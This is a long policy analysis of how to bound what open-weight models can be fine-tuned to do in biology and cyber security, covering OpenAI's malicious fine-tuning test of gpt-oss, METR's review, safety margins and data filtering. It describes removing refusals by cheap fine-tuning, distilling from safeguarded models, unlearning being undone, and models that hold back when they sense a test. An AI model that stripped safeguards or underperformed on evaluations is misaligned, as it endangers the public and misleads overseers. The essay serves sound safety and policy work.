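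Training on the outputs of a stronger model passes the check easily, because the outputs do nothing until somebody trains a model on them. The result counts if the actor could get access to the stronger model, for instance as a paying customer. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that this kind of training closed about 40% of the gap between an open model and an unrestricted frontier model on hazardous chemistry tasks, and that using outputs from a stronger model closed more of it. Wallace and colleagues found no improvement in cyber security when they trained gpt-oss on the successful attempts of an internal OpenAI model. The difference may be due partly to the field and partly to gpt-oss itself, which had already been through extensive reinforcement learning and perhaps had less left to gain.

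The OpenAI test used a teacher that outsiders could not reach, so any gain from it would have raised the ceiling only for someone with the same access. When the teacher is on public sale, the ceiling of an open model's weights depends partly on what other companies sell. This is awkward for the model's developer, who controls neither the product nor its safeguards, but a rule that ignored it would be wrong about the danger.

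Dangerous facts that a model gets from a web search also count toward the ceiling, even if they are not in its weights. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model that its developers had kept from learning about biological threats still answered questions about them well when given the relevant text. A search engine alone would have returned the text and left the reader to work out the answer. In another of Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 received public information about two known software flaws and did the skilled work of combining them into an exploit. This took eight hours of model work, 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40.

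A developer who filters dangerous material out of the training data should therefore measure the ceiling with web access switched on, or the filter will look more effective than it is. Filtering may still lower the ceiling somewhat. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and models may too, although Casper and colleagues know of no direct test in large models. An attacker could also train the model on the missing documents, which Wallace and colleagues mention as a possible source of further gains.

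Whether a secret dataset counts toward the ceiling depends on the budget assumed for the attacker. Tse and colleagues list private data as a sign of a well-resourced actor, while Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker who can collect data in the dangerous field. If a state trains an adapter on unpublished results from its own weapons laboratory, the adapter does not count toward a ceiling defined for professional teams, because no such team could have made it. It would count if the data leaked before date t. Data that a team could buy, gather or generate counts even if nobody has assembled it yet.

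Evaluators can set the ceiling too low or too high, depending on their data. A company without good data on real attacks will underestimate it, and Wallace and colleagues admit that their training set contained no examples of previously unknown software flaws. A government that used classified data would measure a ceiling that outsiders could not reach. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much, if at all, the difficulty of getting training data limits attackers, so a rule should not rely heavily on that difficulty.

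An adapter may also make a model better at one task and worse at the rest. *A Few Steps Further* treats an attack as failed if the modified model has lost its fluency, coherence or usefulness. That is sensible for a model that produces garbled text, which would fail the dangerous tasks anyway. But a model that has become excellent at breaking into networks should count in full even if it can no longer write a decent letter, because the score covers only dangerous tasks.

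Specialized adapters also affect how evaluators should calculate the score. Suppose one adapter scores 80% at finding software flaws and 20% at exploiting them, while another has the opposite scores. Each averages 50%. But adapters are small, so their owner can load one and then the other on the same base weights and reach 80% on both tasks. Evaluators should therefore take the highest score on each task before doing any averaging. Operations that need both skills at once should be included as separate tasks, since swapping adapters would not help with them.

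The remaining case is a company that retrains a model heavily for honest purposes and publishes the result. The company's intentions don't affect the ceiling. Wallace and colleagues note that fine-tuning for general science or defensive security can also produce harmful abilities, and someone other than the company may later misuse the model. The amount of computing power used in retraining does matter. If Cursor published the weights of Composer 2, which it now sells by the token, the model would probably fall outside Kimi K2.5's ceiling at the budget suggested above, because Cursor used more computing power on it than Moonshot used on Kimi K2.5. Composer 2 would then be a new release with its own ceiling, and Cursor would be responsible for it.

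One possible boundary is the European threshold for modifiers, which is one-third of the computing power used to train the original model. Cursor used about nine times that much for Composer 2. For the most powerful models, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* puts the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations, roughly 100,000 times the small adapter run on K3 calculated earlier. A company that crosses it with such a model takes on all the duties for models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the guidelines are not legally binding and that a case-by-case assessment will always be necessary.

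A release rule that borrowed this threshold could leave a gap. If a firm fine-tuned a model using more than the budget in the ceiling's definition but less than a third of the original computing power, the result would fall outside the base model's ceiling and the firm would not count as a provider, so nobody would have assessed the model it published. Raising the budget to the threshold would close the gap but block more releases. The alternative is to require a separate assessment from anyone who publishes a model after exceeding the budget. This is easier than policing small fine-tunes because few firms use that much computing power, and those that do tend to advertise the result.

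## A ceiling measured before release: OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure the ceiling on the model's capabilities after fine-tuning. Its researchers trained the model to develop dangerous abilities, a method they call malicious fine-tuning, and then tested those abilities. Wallace and colleagues note that developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in July that the model needed more safety tests, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. The malicious fine-tuning results contributed to the decision to release the model.

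### The attacker OpenAI assumed

The imagined attacker has a seven-figure computing budget, a good knowledge of machine learning and strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, but could not build such a model from scratch. This description covers most of the adversary budget but includes no deadline.

The attacker's seven-figure budget would probably cover renting the hardware for the final training run. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on H100 graphics cards, which would cost about $2.7 million at $1.30 an hour, the price Huynh gives for the older A100. The attacker can't start from scratch mainly because they lack the data, the staff and the experience gained from failed runs, and a group that hired the right people might acquire some of these.

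OpenAI played the attacker itself, using the same reinforcement-learning software it uses for its own reasoning models. The test favored the attacker, because few outsiders have software as good and some of the biology data took more expertise to assemble than a novice would have. But OpenAI left estimates of the cost of such an attack for later, so nobody can say how much an attacker would have to spend to reach the measured ceiling.

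Wallace and colleagues trained only the larger of the two gpt-oss models, using a near-final version. They covered biology and cyber security, two of the three fields that OpenAI tracks. They left out the third, AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research, because they judged that gpt-oss was far from the danger level in that field and thought a modest amount of extra training would add little.

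### The two kinds of training

After one kind of training, the model refused almost none of the unsafe requests it had learned to refuse, while its scores on general tests, such as a set of graduate-level science questions, held up.

The other kind of training raised the model's skill in one field at a time. For biology, the team trained the model to use a web browser and gave it practice questions on biology and laboratory work. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the team had o3, another OpenAI model, insert errors into published procedures and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

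For cyber security, OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking-competition puzzles where a player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. The team kept the hardest, professional-level challenges out of the training to use as a fair test, and blocked websites that contained solutions. It described its methods only in outline and did not publish the retrained models.

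### Why o3 served as the yardstick

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide when a model's abilities call for stronger safeguards. A model counts as "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had decided that o3, a reasoning model it offered through its own service, was below High in both biology and cyber security. If the retrained gpt-oss scored no better than o3, it would presumably be below High too. ChatGPT Agent, a newer product, could not serve as the benchmark in biology because OpenAI was already treating it as High.

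In the biology tests, the team used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to simulate an attacker who bypasses a hosted model's safeguards or splits a harmful project into innocent-looking requests. In the cyber tests, the team used the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

The comparison is reassuring only to the extent that o3 falls short of the High level. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and reviewed the method, considered o3 close to that level. The model had beaten OpenAI's expert baselines in three of the four biology tests then in use. A model that matched o3 could therefore also be close to High.

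Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with three open models that were already available, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. To estimate what an open model could do with a web browser, they added Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search product that appears to run on DeepSeek R1. These comparisons help show how much danger the release would add. The team did not retrain any of the rival models, so it underestimated what attackers could make of them and probably overstated gpt-oss's lead.

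### Results in biology

The table compares the retrained gpt-oss with human experts on OpenAI's four main biology tests. The expert scores used in the last three rows all come from people with doctorates, most of them in fields such as virology or genetics.

| Test | Material | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
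| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how rarely written down | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Above the individual, not above the group |
| ProtocolQA | 108 published laboratory procedures with a serious error | 42% for the median expert, 54% for the higher baseline | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | 52 unpublished procedures, written by scientists who had used them | 36.4% for a strong individual | Below |

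Retraining raised scores substantially on some of these tests, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. The effect of refusals is clearest on the long written questions, where the released version had scored zero. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on Tacit Knowledge and lower on the other three tests.

The verdict depended mostly on the two tests of finding errors in procedures. They measure whether a model can help when an experiment has failed, a point where someone without laboratory experience is likely to get stuck. OpenAI added TroubleshootingBench because its questions do not appear online, so no model could have learned the answers in training. Both the original and the retrained gpt-oss did significantly better on it than the other open models, but worse than the strong individual expert.

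SecureBio, a non-profit that works on the risks of biotechnology, ran four further tests, on pathogens, molecular biology, virology and rare expert knowledge. On average, the retrained gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. But OpenAI says in the model card that SecureBio found the model below o3 "in overall reliability and depth" on a wider set of tasks, which included biological design and manual probing by experts. SecureBio finished its tests before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out. OpenAI later tested both and found them competitive with the retrained gpt-oss.

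Two smaller experiments looked for ability that the training had missed. In the first, several copies of the model answered each question and the most common answer was used, which did not raise the scores. The second examined the effect of OpenAI's cutting several biology datasets roughly in half before training gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose training data had no such cut. Once both models had learned to comply, they scored about the same in biology. The researchers took this as a hint that an attacker could not quickly gain much by restoring the data, but they did not try restoring it.

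### Results in cyber security

Retraining barely improved the model's hacking. Its score on the professional-level challenges rose slightly, but the gain was within the margin of error and left the model three points below o3. The team gave the models a dozen tries at each challenge and counted it as solved if any try succeeded.

A harder test used five simulated computer networks, where the model had to plan an attack and carry out each step in order. No model, including o3, completed any of them without hints. Wallace and colleagues imply that some attempts succeeded with hints, while the model card reports that none did. The two publications used slightly different versions of gpt-oss, which may account for part of the difference.

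The training that had helped in biology helped little on the cyber tasks. The original model never refused these tasks, so training it to comply made no difference. The retrained model did not try to use its browser in 74% of cases, and browsing produced useful information in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach. Extra practice on hacking puzzles was unlikely to fix these weaknesses in a model that had already had so much general training.

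The team then tried three more methods: the training described earlier on an internal model's successful attempts, having gpt-oss choose the best of several possible next steps, and allowing a larger number of full attempts. None added more than four percentage points or brought the model up to o3's level.

To estimate what far more tries would achieve, Wallace and colleagues fitted a formula to their results:

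P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance that a single try succeeds, k is the number of tries and P(k) is the chance that at least one of them works. The exponent α allows for tries that fail for the same reason. If α is 1, the tries are independent, and a one-in-eight chance grows to about 74% over ten tries, as in the Chrome example earlier. If α were 0.5, ten tries would count as only about three, and the chance would be about 34%.

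By this estimate, gpt-oss would need 367 tries to solve 75% of the professional challenges. A well-funded attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of the software, but hundreds of failed attempts on someone else's live network would probably attract attention. The figure is only a rough guide because it comes from extending a curve from a dozen or so tries to several hundred.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews such results, concluded that the retrained model had not reached High in either field.

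### METR's review

Before running the final tests on gpt-oss, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. The reviewers received a draft of the paper, details of the training data and results from a trial run on o4-mini, and had an hour to question OpenAI's researchers. The review came early enough for their advice to change the method.

METR could recommend additional tests or ways to draw out more of the model's dangerous abilities, provided that OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days using data it could get. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. Its nondisclosure agreement required OpenAI's approval before publication, and at OpenAI's request it removed one reference to differences between an early draft and the published paper. METR says that its conclusions did not change.

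Six of METR's 17 recommendations were urgent. One was to check ProtocolQA, because it was the only one of the four earlier biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. An earlier version of the test turned out to overestimate performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. Another was to train on material closer to ProtocolQA, which OpenAI did with the practice data containing deliberately inserted errors. OpenAI also stated its assumptions about the attacker more clearly and separated failures caused by refusal from failures of ability.

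METR writes that OpenAI indicated it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, but METR's own table adds up to eight. The model card gives only combined totals for the three reviewers, which show that OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent.

One of the three urgent recommendations that OpenAI turned down was a reviewer's suggestion to calculate combined scores for closed and open models, to see how well an attacker could use an open model where a closed one refuses. OpenAI replied that the calculation would show little because its closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions that make up most of its tests. That is a fair reason to skip the calculation, but it leaves open how much gpt-oss would help an attacker who already pays for a stronger model and needs an open one only for requests the stronger model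 refuses.

METR's main remaining complaint is that OpenAI has not published clear criteria for when a model counts as High, such as which expert scores it would have to beat. The model card lists the strong expert's score of 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench as an indicative threshold, but it gives no rule for combining the results of different tests. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI answered that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, meaning ones fixed in advance. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

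Several of the results were close. The retrained model beat the experts on some biology tests and lost on others, so the verdict depends on which tests count for most. If the limits are secret, outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI applied them or whether it has changed them since the previous model. METR would prefer developers to publish limits that do not change with each new model. As a compromise, a developer could share any updated limits with the public or with reviewers before testing begins.

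METR also noted that OpenAI's assumptions left out an honest company that heavily retrains a model and publishes the result. METR's example is a biology start-up with more resources than the assumed attacker. Such a company could have better data than OpenAI had, and an attacker who started from its model would benefit from the company's data and training. OpenAI did not ask METR to assess this case.

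### How far the result can be trusted

OpenAI's test shows, for one model, that a developer can use its own tools to estimate a ceiling before release. A competent team did the work and changed parts of it in response to outside criticism. An independent organisation also tested the retrained model in biology. This is stronger evidence than a count of refusals, and it shows that developers could comply with a rule requiring such a test.

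The estimate has errors in both directions. OpenAI's training software and staff probably got more out of the model than most attackers could, but its datasets were small and its scaffolds were simple. The researchers cite work in which a more elaborate scaffold, which keeps track of progress and hands parts of a task to other copies of a model, improved results in hacking. They also say they did not fully explore specialised security software or combinations with other models, so the true ceiling may be higher than the measured scores.

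Some of the scores have margins of error several percentage points wide, especially in cyber security, and the gaps between gpt-oss and rival models are about the same size. Most of the tests are harmless stand-ins, so even an exact score would not show how much easier the model makes a complete attack.

OpenAI also had the most to gain from a favourable result, and it designed the test, chose the comparison models, set the thresholds and decided whether to release the weights. Nothing in the published record suggests that it skewed the outcome, and it reported unflattering results, including the large improvement in biology. But a government that relied on this procedure for a binding rule would need somebody else to set the thresholds, and preferably to repeat the training.

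Outsiders can now repeat some of the work because the weights of gpt-oss are public. But they cannot use OpenAI's software, and their results come too late to affect the decision to release the model. While a company is still deciding whether to release a model's weights, only the company and people it gives access to can run the test.

### What has happened since

Several generations of stronger models have followed o3, and Moonshot has replaced Kimi K2 more than once. The lead of closed models has also shrunk. The Decoder reports that the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber security, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The gpt-oss results therefore show that the ceiling for gpt-oss was below a particular threshold in August 2025, but they do not show that an open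 model released in 2026 would also fall below it. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

No developer or government institute appears to have published a comparable test of a 2026 open-weight release, in which it trained the model for greater skill in a dangerous field before the weights were released. Tse and colleagues call worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open release, and they cite research that tailored open models to biological and cyber misuse. Z.AI co-wrote that framework. Yet their account of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 release doesn't mention any attempt to fine-tune the model for harm. It describes vetted security partners testing the model in controlled settings, then wider access, then publication of the weights once the safety evaluations were complete.

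Several other tests did part of what OpenAI's did. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview with Steph Guerra, who leads the institute's work on AI and biotechnology, describes a study of several open-weight models. Her team found that their capabilities were quite comparable to those of frontier models and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. Removing safeguards resembles the half of OpenAI's test that made the model comply, as does Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3 with weakened refusals, described earlier. Guerra cautions that getting information from a model is one small step towards a biological attack, and that testing the risk from start to finish is very hard.

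The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on cyber and biology tasks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and refused none of the tasks. Claude refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the cyber tests on it. Training a model like GLM-5.2 to comply would add little, so the open question is how much more skilled it would become with further training.

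Governments have come closest to testing a model when a release rule would require it, before the weights are published. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test that the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran while Moonshot was still preparing to publish K3's weights. K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at developing exploits but beat GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. According to TechInformed, the agencies ran only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted, and they based their overall estimate on a single benchmark.

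Repeating OpenAI's method on K3 would be much more expensive. K3 uses about twenty times as many weights to process a token as gpt-oss-120b, which uses 5.1 billion, and the computation needed for each token of training rises roughly in proportion. There would also be little time, because Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, 11 days later. OpenAI had allowed 14 business days just for changes that outside reviewers might suggest.

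## From a test result to a safe limit

If a developer runs a test like OpenAI's before release and the retrained model scores below the release threshold, the regulator still has to decide whether the score is far enough below it. Other people will keep modifying the model for years, and some may get more out of it than the developer's team did. A release rule therefore needs a safety margin between the highest measured score and the threshold, large enough to cover what the test missed and what attackers later learn to do with the same weights.

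### Why a fine-tuning test gives a lower bound

A test tries only a few of the modifications within an attacker's budget, so its best score is a lower bound on what an attacker could reach. If the best attempt scores 52, another team could score higher with different data or a better training method.

Suppose three teams test a model before release and twenty teams of attackers work on it afterwards, all equally skilled and working independently. Each of the 23 teams is equally likely to get the highest score, so the chance that a tester gets it is 3/23, or about 13%. Otherwise, at least one attacker beats every tester. With ten testing teams, the testers' chance would still be only one in three. Their chance is higher if they are more skilled than the attackers, as OpenAI's staff probably were. The winning attacker might also be ahead by only a point or two.

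Tse and colleagues seem to claim more when they write that simulated tampering provides "tighter upper bounds" than tests that only send the model prompts. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which they cite, compared the two kinds of test on Llama 3, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights. The researchers used eight methods to make the model forget hazardous biology, then tried to recover the knowledge from 65 of the resulting versions. On 64 of the 65, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best of five prompt-based attacks. UK AISI then supplied prompt-based attacks that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well as these on 60 of the 65.

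A fine-tuning result is therefore a reasonable estimate of the most that people could get from a model by prompting it. The evidence for this is a pattern observed in one small model family, with a few exceptions. The estimate is useful to a company that hosts its model and lets customers send only text. It does not limit what attackers could get from an open model, because they can fine-tune it too, and may get more from it than the testers did.

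In the same experiments, Che and colleagues tried nine fine-tuning attacks on a version protected by a method called TAR, and only one raised the score by more than 10 percentage points. An evaluator who had run only the other eight would have reported that the model resisted fine-tuning.

### What a single test is likely to miss

Some of the shortfall comes from the testers' materials. Besides the small datasets and simple scaffolds mentioned earlier, Wallace and colleagues point to a possible gap in the model's knowledge. They write that many harmful abilities depend more on combining facts about the world than on reasoning. Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model can already do, so it may be a poor way to supply missing facts. More pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, might supply more of them, especially if it included the documents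 OpenAI had filtered out.

A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Tse and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Training a model to score well should reduce this problem, since the training rewards its best attempts. But a model that holds back whenever a setting looks like a test may also hold back during the training, and its score would then understate its abilities.

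Estimates of the shortfall vary widely. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) raised an AI agent's score on a set of hacking puzzles by more than 40%, enough to take a score of 30 to 42. They used eight hours of computing on an H100 card, which would cost about $10 at the price Huynh gives for the older A100 and somewhat more at H100 prices. Hacking suits this kind of improvement because an attacker can usually check at once whether an attempt worked and keep what succeeds.

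OpenAI's much larger effort barely improved gpt-oss's hacking ability, perhaps because of the model's earlier training. How much a test misses therefore depends on how much effort the developer put in before release, so a regulator can't use one study to set a standard allowance for every model.

### How the ceiling rises after release

Even a perfect test would go out of date, because methods improve and computing gets cheaper. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure the gains from better methods on a common scale. Williams and colleagues take their fivefold and twentyfold figures from this survey.

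Their measure is the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with computing power C scores p after some technique is applied. If a model without the technique would have needed computing power C′ to reach p, the gain is C′/C. In one of their cases, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion weights produced 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem, and a second model picked the best. It outscored a version with 175 billion weights that did not use this technique. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much computing to train, so the gain was more than 26. Training the second model took only about 0.05% as much computing as the original training, but each answer then took about 200 times as much computing to produce.

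Another case from Davidson and colleagues allows a rough conversion of compute gains into test points. On a mathematics test, a model with about 200 times the training compute of a smaller one scored 72%, against 52% for the smaller model. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, as they assumed, a fivefold gain is worth about 6 points and a twentyfold gain about 11. These figures describe one test from 2023, but they suggest that a single cheap technique could use up a margin of several points.

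Davidson and colleagues had reservations about their estimates. They ran no experiments and relied on published results from researchers who may have chosen tests that made their techniques look good. An estimate can also be high because extra training does little to improve scores on the test. One estimate exceeded a millionfold, and they considered some of the figures implausible. They expected diminishing returns from combining several techniques but had too little data to check. Many of the gains were also narrow, such as better arithmetic from learning to use a calculator. Narrow gains still matter for a release rule, because an attacker may need the model to improve in only one field.

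Newer measurements also differ on the size of the gains. The extra methods tried to improve gpt-oss's hacking added at most four points, while Cursor's second model built on Kimi K2.5 scored 7.6 points higher than its first on Terminal-Bench 2.0. These figures come from comparing techniques or training runs, but a regulator would want a record of how much one set of weights improved over a year or two at a fixed budget.

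An open model can also become more capable after release because people can train it on the answers of newer, stronger models. Davidson and colleagues describe Orca, a model with 13 billion weights that learned from the answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tasks. They point out that this method cannot improve the strongest model, which has no better teacher. An open model released at the frontier would therefore begin to gain from it only when somebody sold access to a better model. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that stronger teachers closed more of the gap in hazardous chemistry, which also suggests that open models can gain more as newer models improve.

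### An example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A regulator sets the release threshold at 60 on a test of one dangerous ability. The model as released scores 38. Three independent teams fine-tune it within the agreed budget and reach 46, 49 and 52. The regulator expects better methods to add one point a month after release.

| Starting point | At release | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
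|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model as released | 38 | 44 | 50 | 62 |
| Weakest team | 46 | 52 | 58 | 70 |
| Middle team | 49 | 55 | 61 | 73 |
| Strongest team | 52 | 58 | 64 | 76 |

The estimate should start from the strongest team's score of 52, because the ceiling is a maximum and averaging would discard the best evidence. The model reaches 58 at six months, which passes, but it crosses the threshold after eight months and reaches 64 at twelve, so it fails on a twelve-month horizon.

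Testing by more than one team changes the outcome. If the developer had hired only the weakest team, the estimate for twelve months would have been 58, and the regulator would have approved a model that the other two results rule out. A developer that reported only the released model's score could have claimed almost two years of safety.

The general rule is to allow release only if

L + u + gT ≤ R,

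where L is the best measured score, u is an allowance for what the testers missed, g is the expected gain per month, T is the horizon in months and R is the release threshold. With L at 52, R at 60 and g at one point a month, u and T can add up to no more than eight. On a six-month horizon, the regulator can allow for testers who missed two points. If they missed three, the model fails.

The growth rate matters as much as the horizon. If the score rises by half a point a month, the model would reach 58 after twelve months and pass. If it rises by one and a half points a month, the model would reach 61 after only six months and fail. The evidence on growth is too limited to choose confidently between these rates. A cautious regulator would use the higher one, and the developer could fairly object that nobody had shown it to be right.

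### Setting a margin and a horizon for weights that nobody can recall

A company that hosts a model can accept a small safety margin, because it can watch for trouble and withdraw the model. Davidson and colleagues recommended a "safety buffer", meaning that protective measures should start at a lower level of capability than the one that causes concern. They thought the buffer could be smaller if developers monitored how people used and enhanced the model and responded as its abilities grew. A developer that has published the weights can do very little of this, so it must rely almost entirely on the margin. Tse and colleagues therefore want open models to count as crossing a danger level at a lower measured capability than closed ones.

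One way to build in a margin is to set a low bar for passing tests of dangerous capability. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a dangerous task as passed if the model managed it in 10% of attempts, and treated the warning level as reached once the model passed half the tasks. Testers can apply this rule directly, but its margin isn't set to cover a particular number of months, so an open release would need a further margin for growth.

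Che and colleagues compare testing AI models to structural engineering, where designers make buildings strong enough to bear several times the load they expect. The comparison supports testing under harsher conditions than ordinary use. It is less helpful for choosing the size of a margin, because engineers have long experience of how materials fail and can measure loads in units that mean the same thing for every building. Doubling a score of 52 out of 100 would be meaningless. A margin in months of expected progress is easier to interpret and to check against later events.

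The horizon is harder to choose because published weights remain usable indefinitely. If the ceiling keeps rising at any steady rate, every model eventually crosses a fixed threshold, so a rule with an unlimited horizon would forbid every useful release. The regulator has to pick a date after which it accepts that the model may exceed today's threshold, and justify that date.

Better defences could supply that reason. Tse and colleagues argue that the same capability can be above or below the acceptable level depending on how well a society can withstand harm. Their examples of defences include AI-assisted detection of cyber attacks and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Suppose better defences raised the tolerable score in the invented example by half a point a month. The gap between ceiling and threshold would then shrink by only half a point a month, and the model would stay under the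 threshold for sixteen months, twice as long as before. If defences raised the threshold as fast as the ceiling rose, the model would never cross it.

The horizon should therefore be at least as long as defenders need to prepare. That time probably differs by field. A company can sometimes repair a software flaw within days, although many users install the repair much later. Preparing for a new biological threat can require laws, laboratories and stocks of medicine, which take years. A twelve-month horizon might be too long for some cyber abilities and too short for biology. A government that shortens the horizon because it expects good defences should be able to show that somebody is paying for them.

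A developer can also reduce the uncertainty by waiting, since it can publish the weights later. Tse and colleagues suggest intermediate steps such as access for vetted researchers or downloads for approved users. In the example, the developer could host the model for six months and then ask the same three teams to try again with the latest methods. If the best score rose only from 52 to 54, growth would be a third of a point a month, and the score would take another eighteen months to reach 60. If the best score rose to 58, publishing would be a mistake. Waiting doesn't change the ceiling, but it gives the regulator a measured growth rate instead of a guess and gives defenders six months to prepare.

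Retesting after publication cannot bring the weights back, but it can still warn defenders that an old model has become more dangerous and improve the estimate of growth for the next release. The regulator should fix the margin and horizon before anyone sees the scores, for the same reason that METR wanted OpenAI to share its thresholds. Both numbers are judgements that governments could easily dispute, and a wide margin keeps models from researchers, firms that must process private data on their own machines, and speakers of languages that commercial developers neglect.

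### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

A developer whose model would fail such a test might try to limit the dangerous capability that fine-tuning could produce. The most promising method is to leave dangerous material out of pretraining, so that there is less for an attacker to recover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text, and varying how much biology the training data contained.

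The filter had up to two stages. A program first searched every document for terms associated with biological threats. Documents containing fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the pretraining documents, went straight into the training data. A small language model, trained on examples of dangerous and ordinary text, could then check the rest and let the harmless ones through. The second stage used an estimated 0.83% of the computing power that went into training the main model, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 cards.

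The strongest version skipped the second check and removed every document that the word search had flagged. These made up 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage with more specialised material. O'Brien and colleagues accepted losing many harmless documents in order to miss fewer harmful ones.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with multiple-choice questions about biology that are harmless but related to biological threats. The filtered models did poorly on these questions but no worse than unfiltered models on tests of unrelated knowledge. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on threat-related text. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added only after training.

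This is a large improvement, but the attack was small compared with the adversary budget suggested earlier. At Tinker's July price for a model of similar size, training on 300 million tokens would cost about $130. Those tokens also amount to only about 0.05% of the text on which the models were originally trained. An attacker with millions of dollars could train for far longer if enough suitable text existed. The models were also weak. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training the unfiltered one when it reached 50% on the biology questions, where guessing gives 25%.

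The more serious weakness is that a filtered model can still use dangerous text supplied with the question. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, helped against this. But none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with supplied text, and anyone who downloads the weights can do both.

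Researchers also disagree about why the filtered models resist tampering. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), Rosati, Carbo and colleagues argue from short experiments on the same models that the missing data may not be the main cause. They limit that conclusion to those runs.

Other attempts at filtering have had mixed results. OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss's biology data had no substantial effect on the scores. Casper and colleagues suggest that removing a whole scientific field works better than removing a narrow topic or a tendency such as rudeness. They consider it unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need stricter filters. A large model might pick up a subject from the few documents that slip through, or work out dangerous conclusions from harmless ones. Filtering is also a doubtful remedy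 for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

A developer has to choose the filter before the main training run starts, and learns whether it lowered the ceiling only after the run has finished. If the model then failed the release test, the developer would have to pay for another run or keep the weights private.

### Safeguards that resist fine-tuning

Developers would much prefer a safeguard they could add to a finished model. Researchers working on tamper resistance try to train a model so that later fine-tuning cannot easily undo its safety training or restore abilities the developer has suppressed. In one branch of this work, called unlearning, they try to remove the model's knowledge of a subject.

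Che and colleagues' results show how far unlearning fell short in 2025. Before unlearning, their model answered 70% of the biology questions correctly. Afterward, the best version from each of the eight methods scored between 24% and 32%, close to guessing. The strongest attack that altered the model brought seven of the eight back to between 57% and 71%. Fine-tuning needed no more than 16 training steps and 128 examples, and for six of the methods a single step recovered more than 25 points. The eighth method, TAR, had largely ruined the model, which scored 1.2 out of 10 on a conversation test where the original scored 7.8.

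This suggests that most of the methods hid the knowledge without removing it. Tse and colleagues conclude the same about unlearning in general, and report that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods. They also warn that the usual tests can make these defences look more durable than they are.

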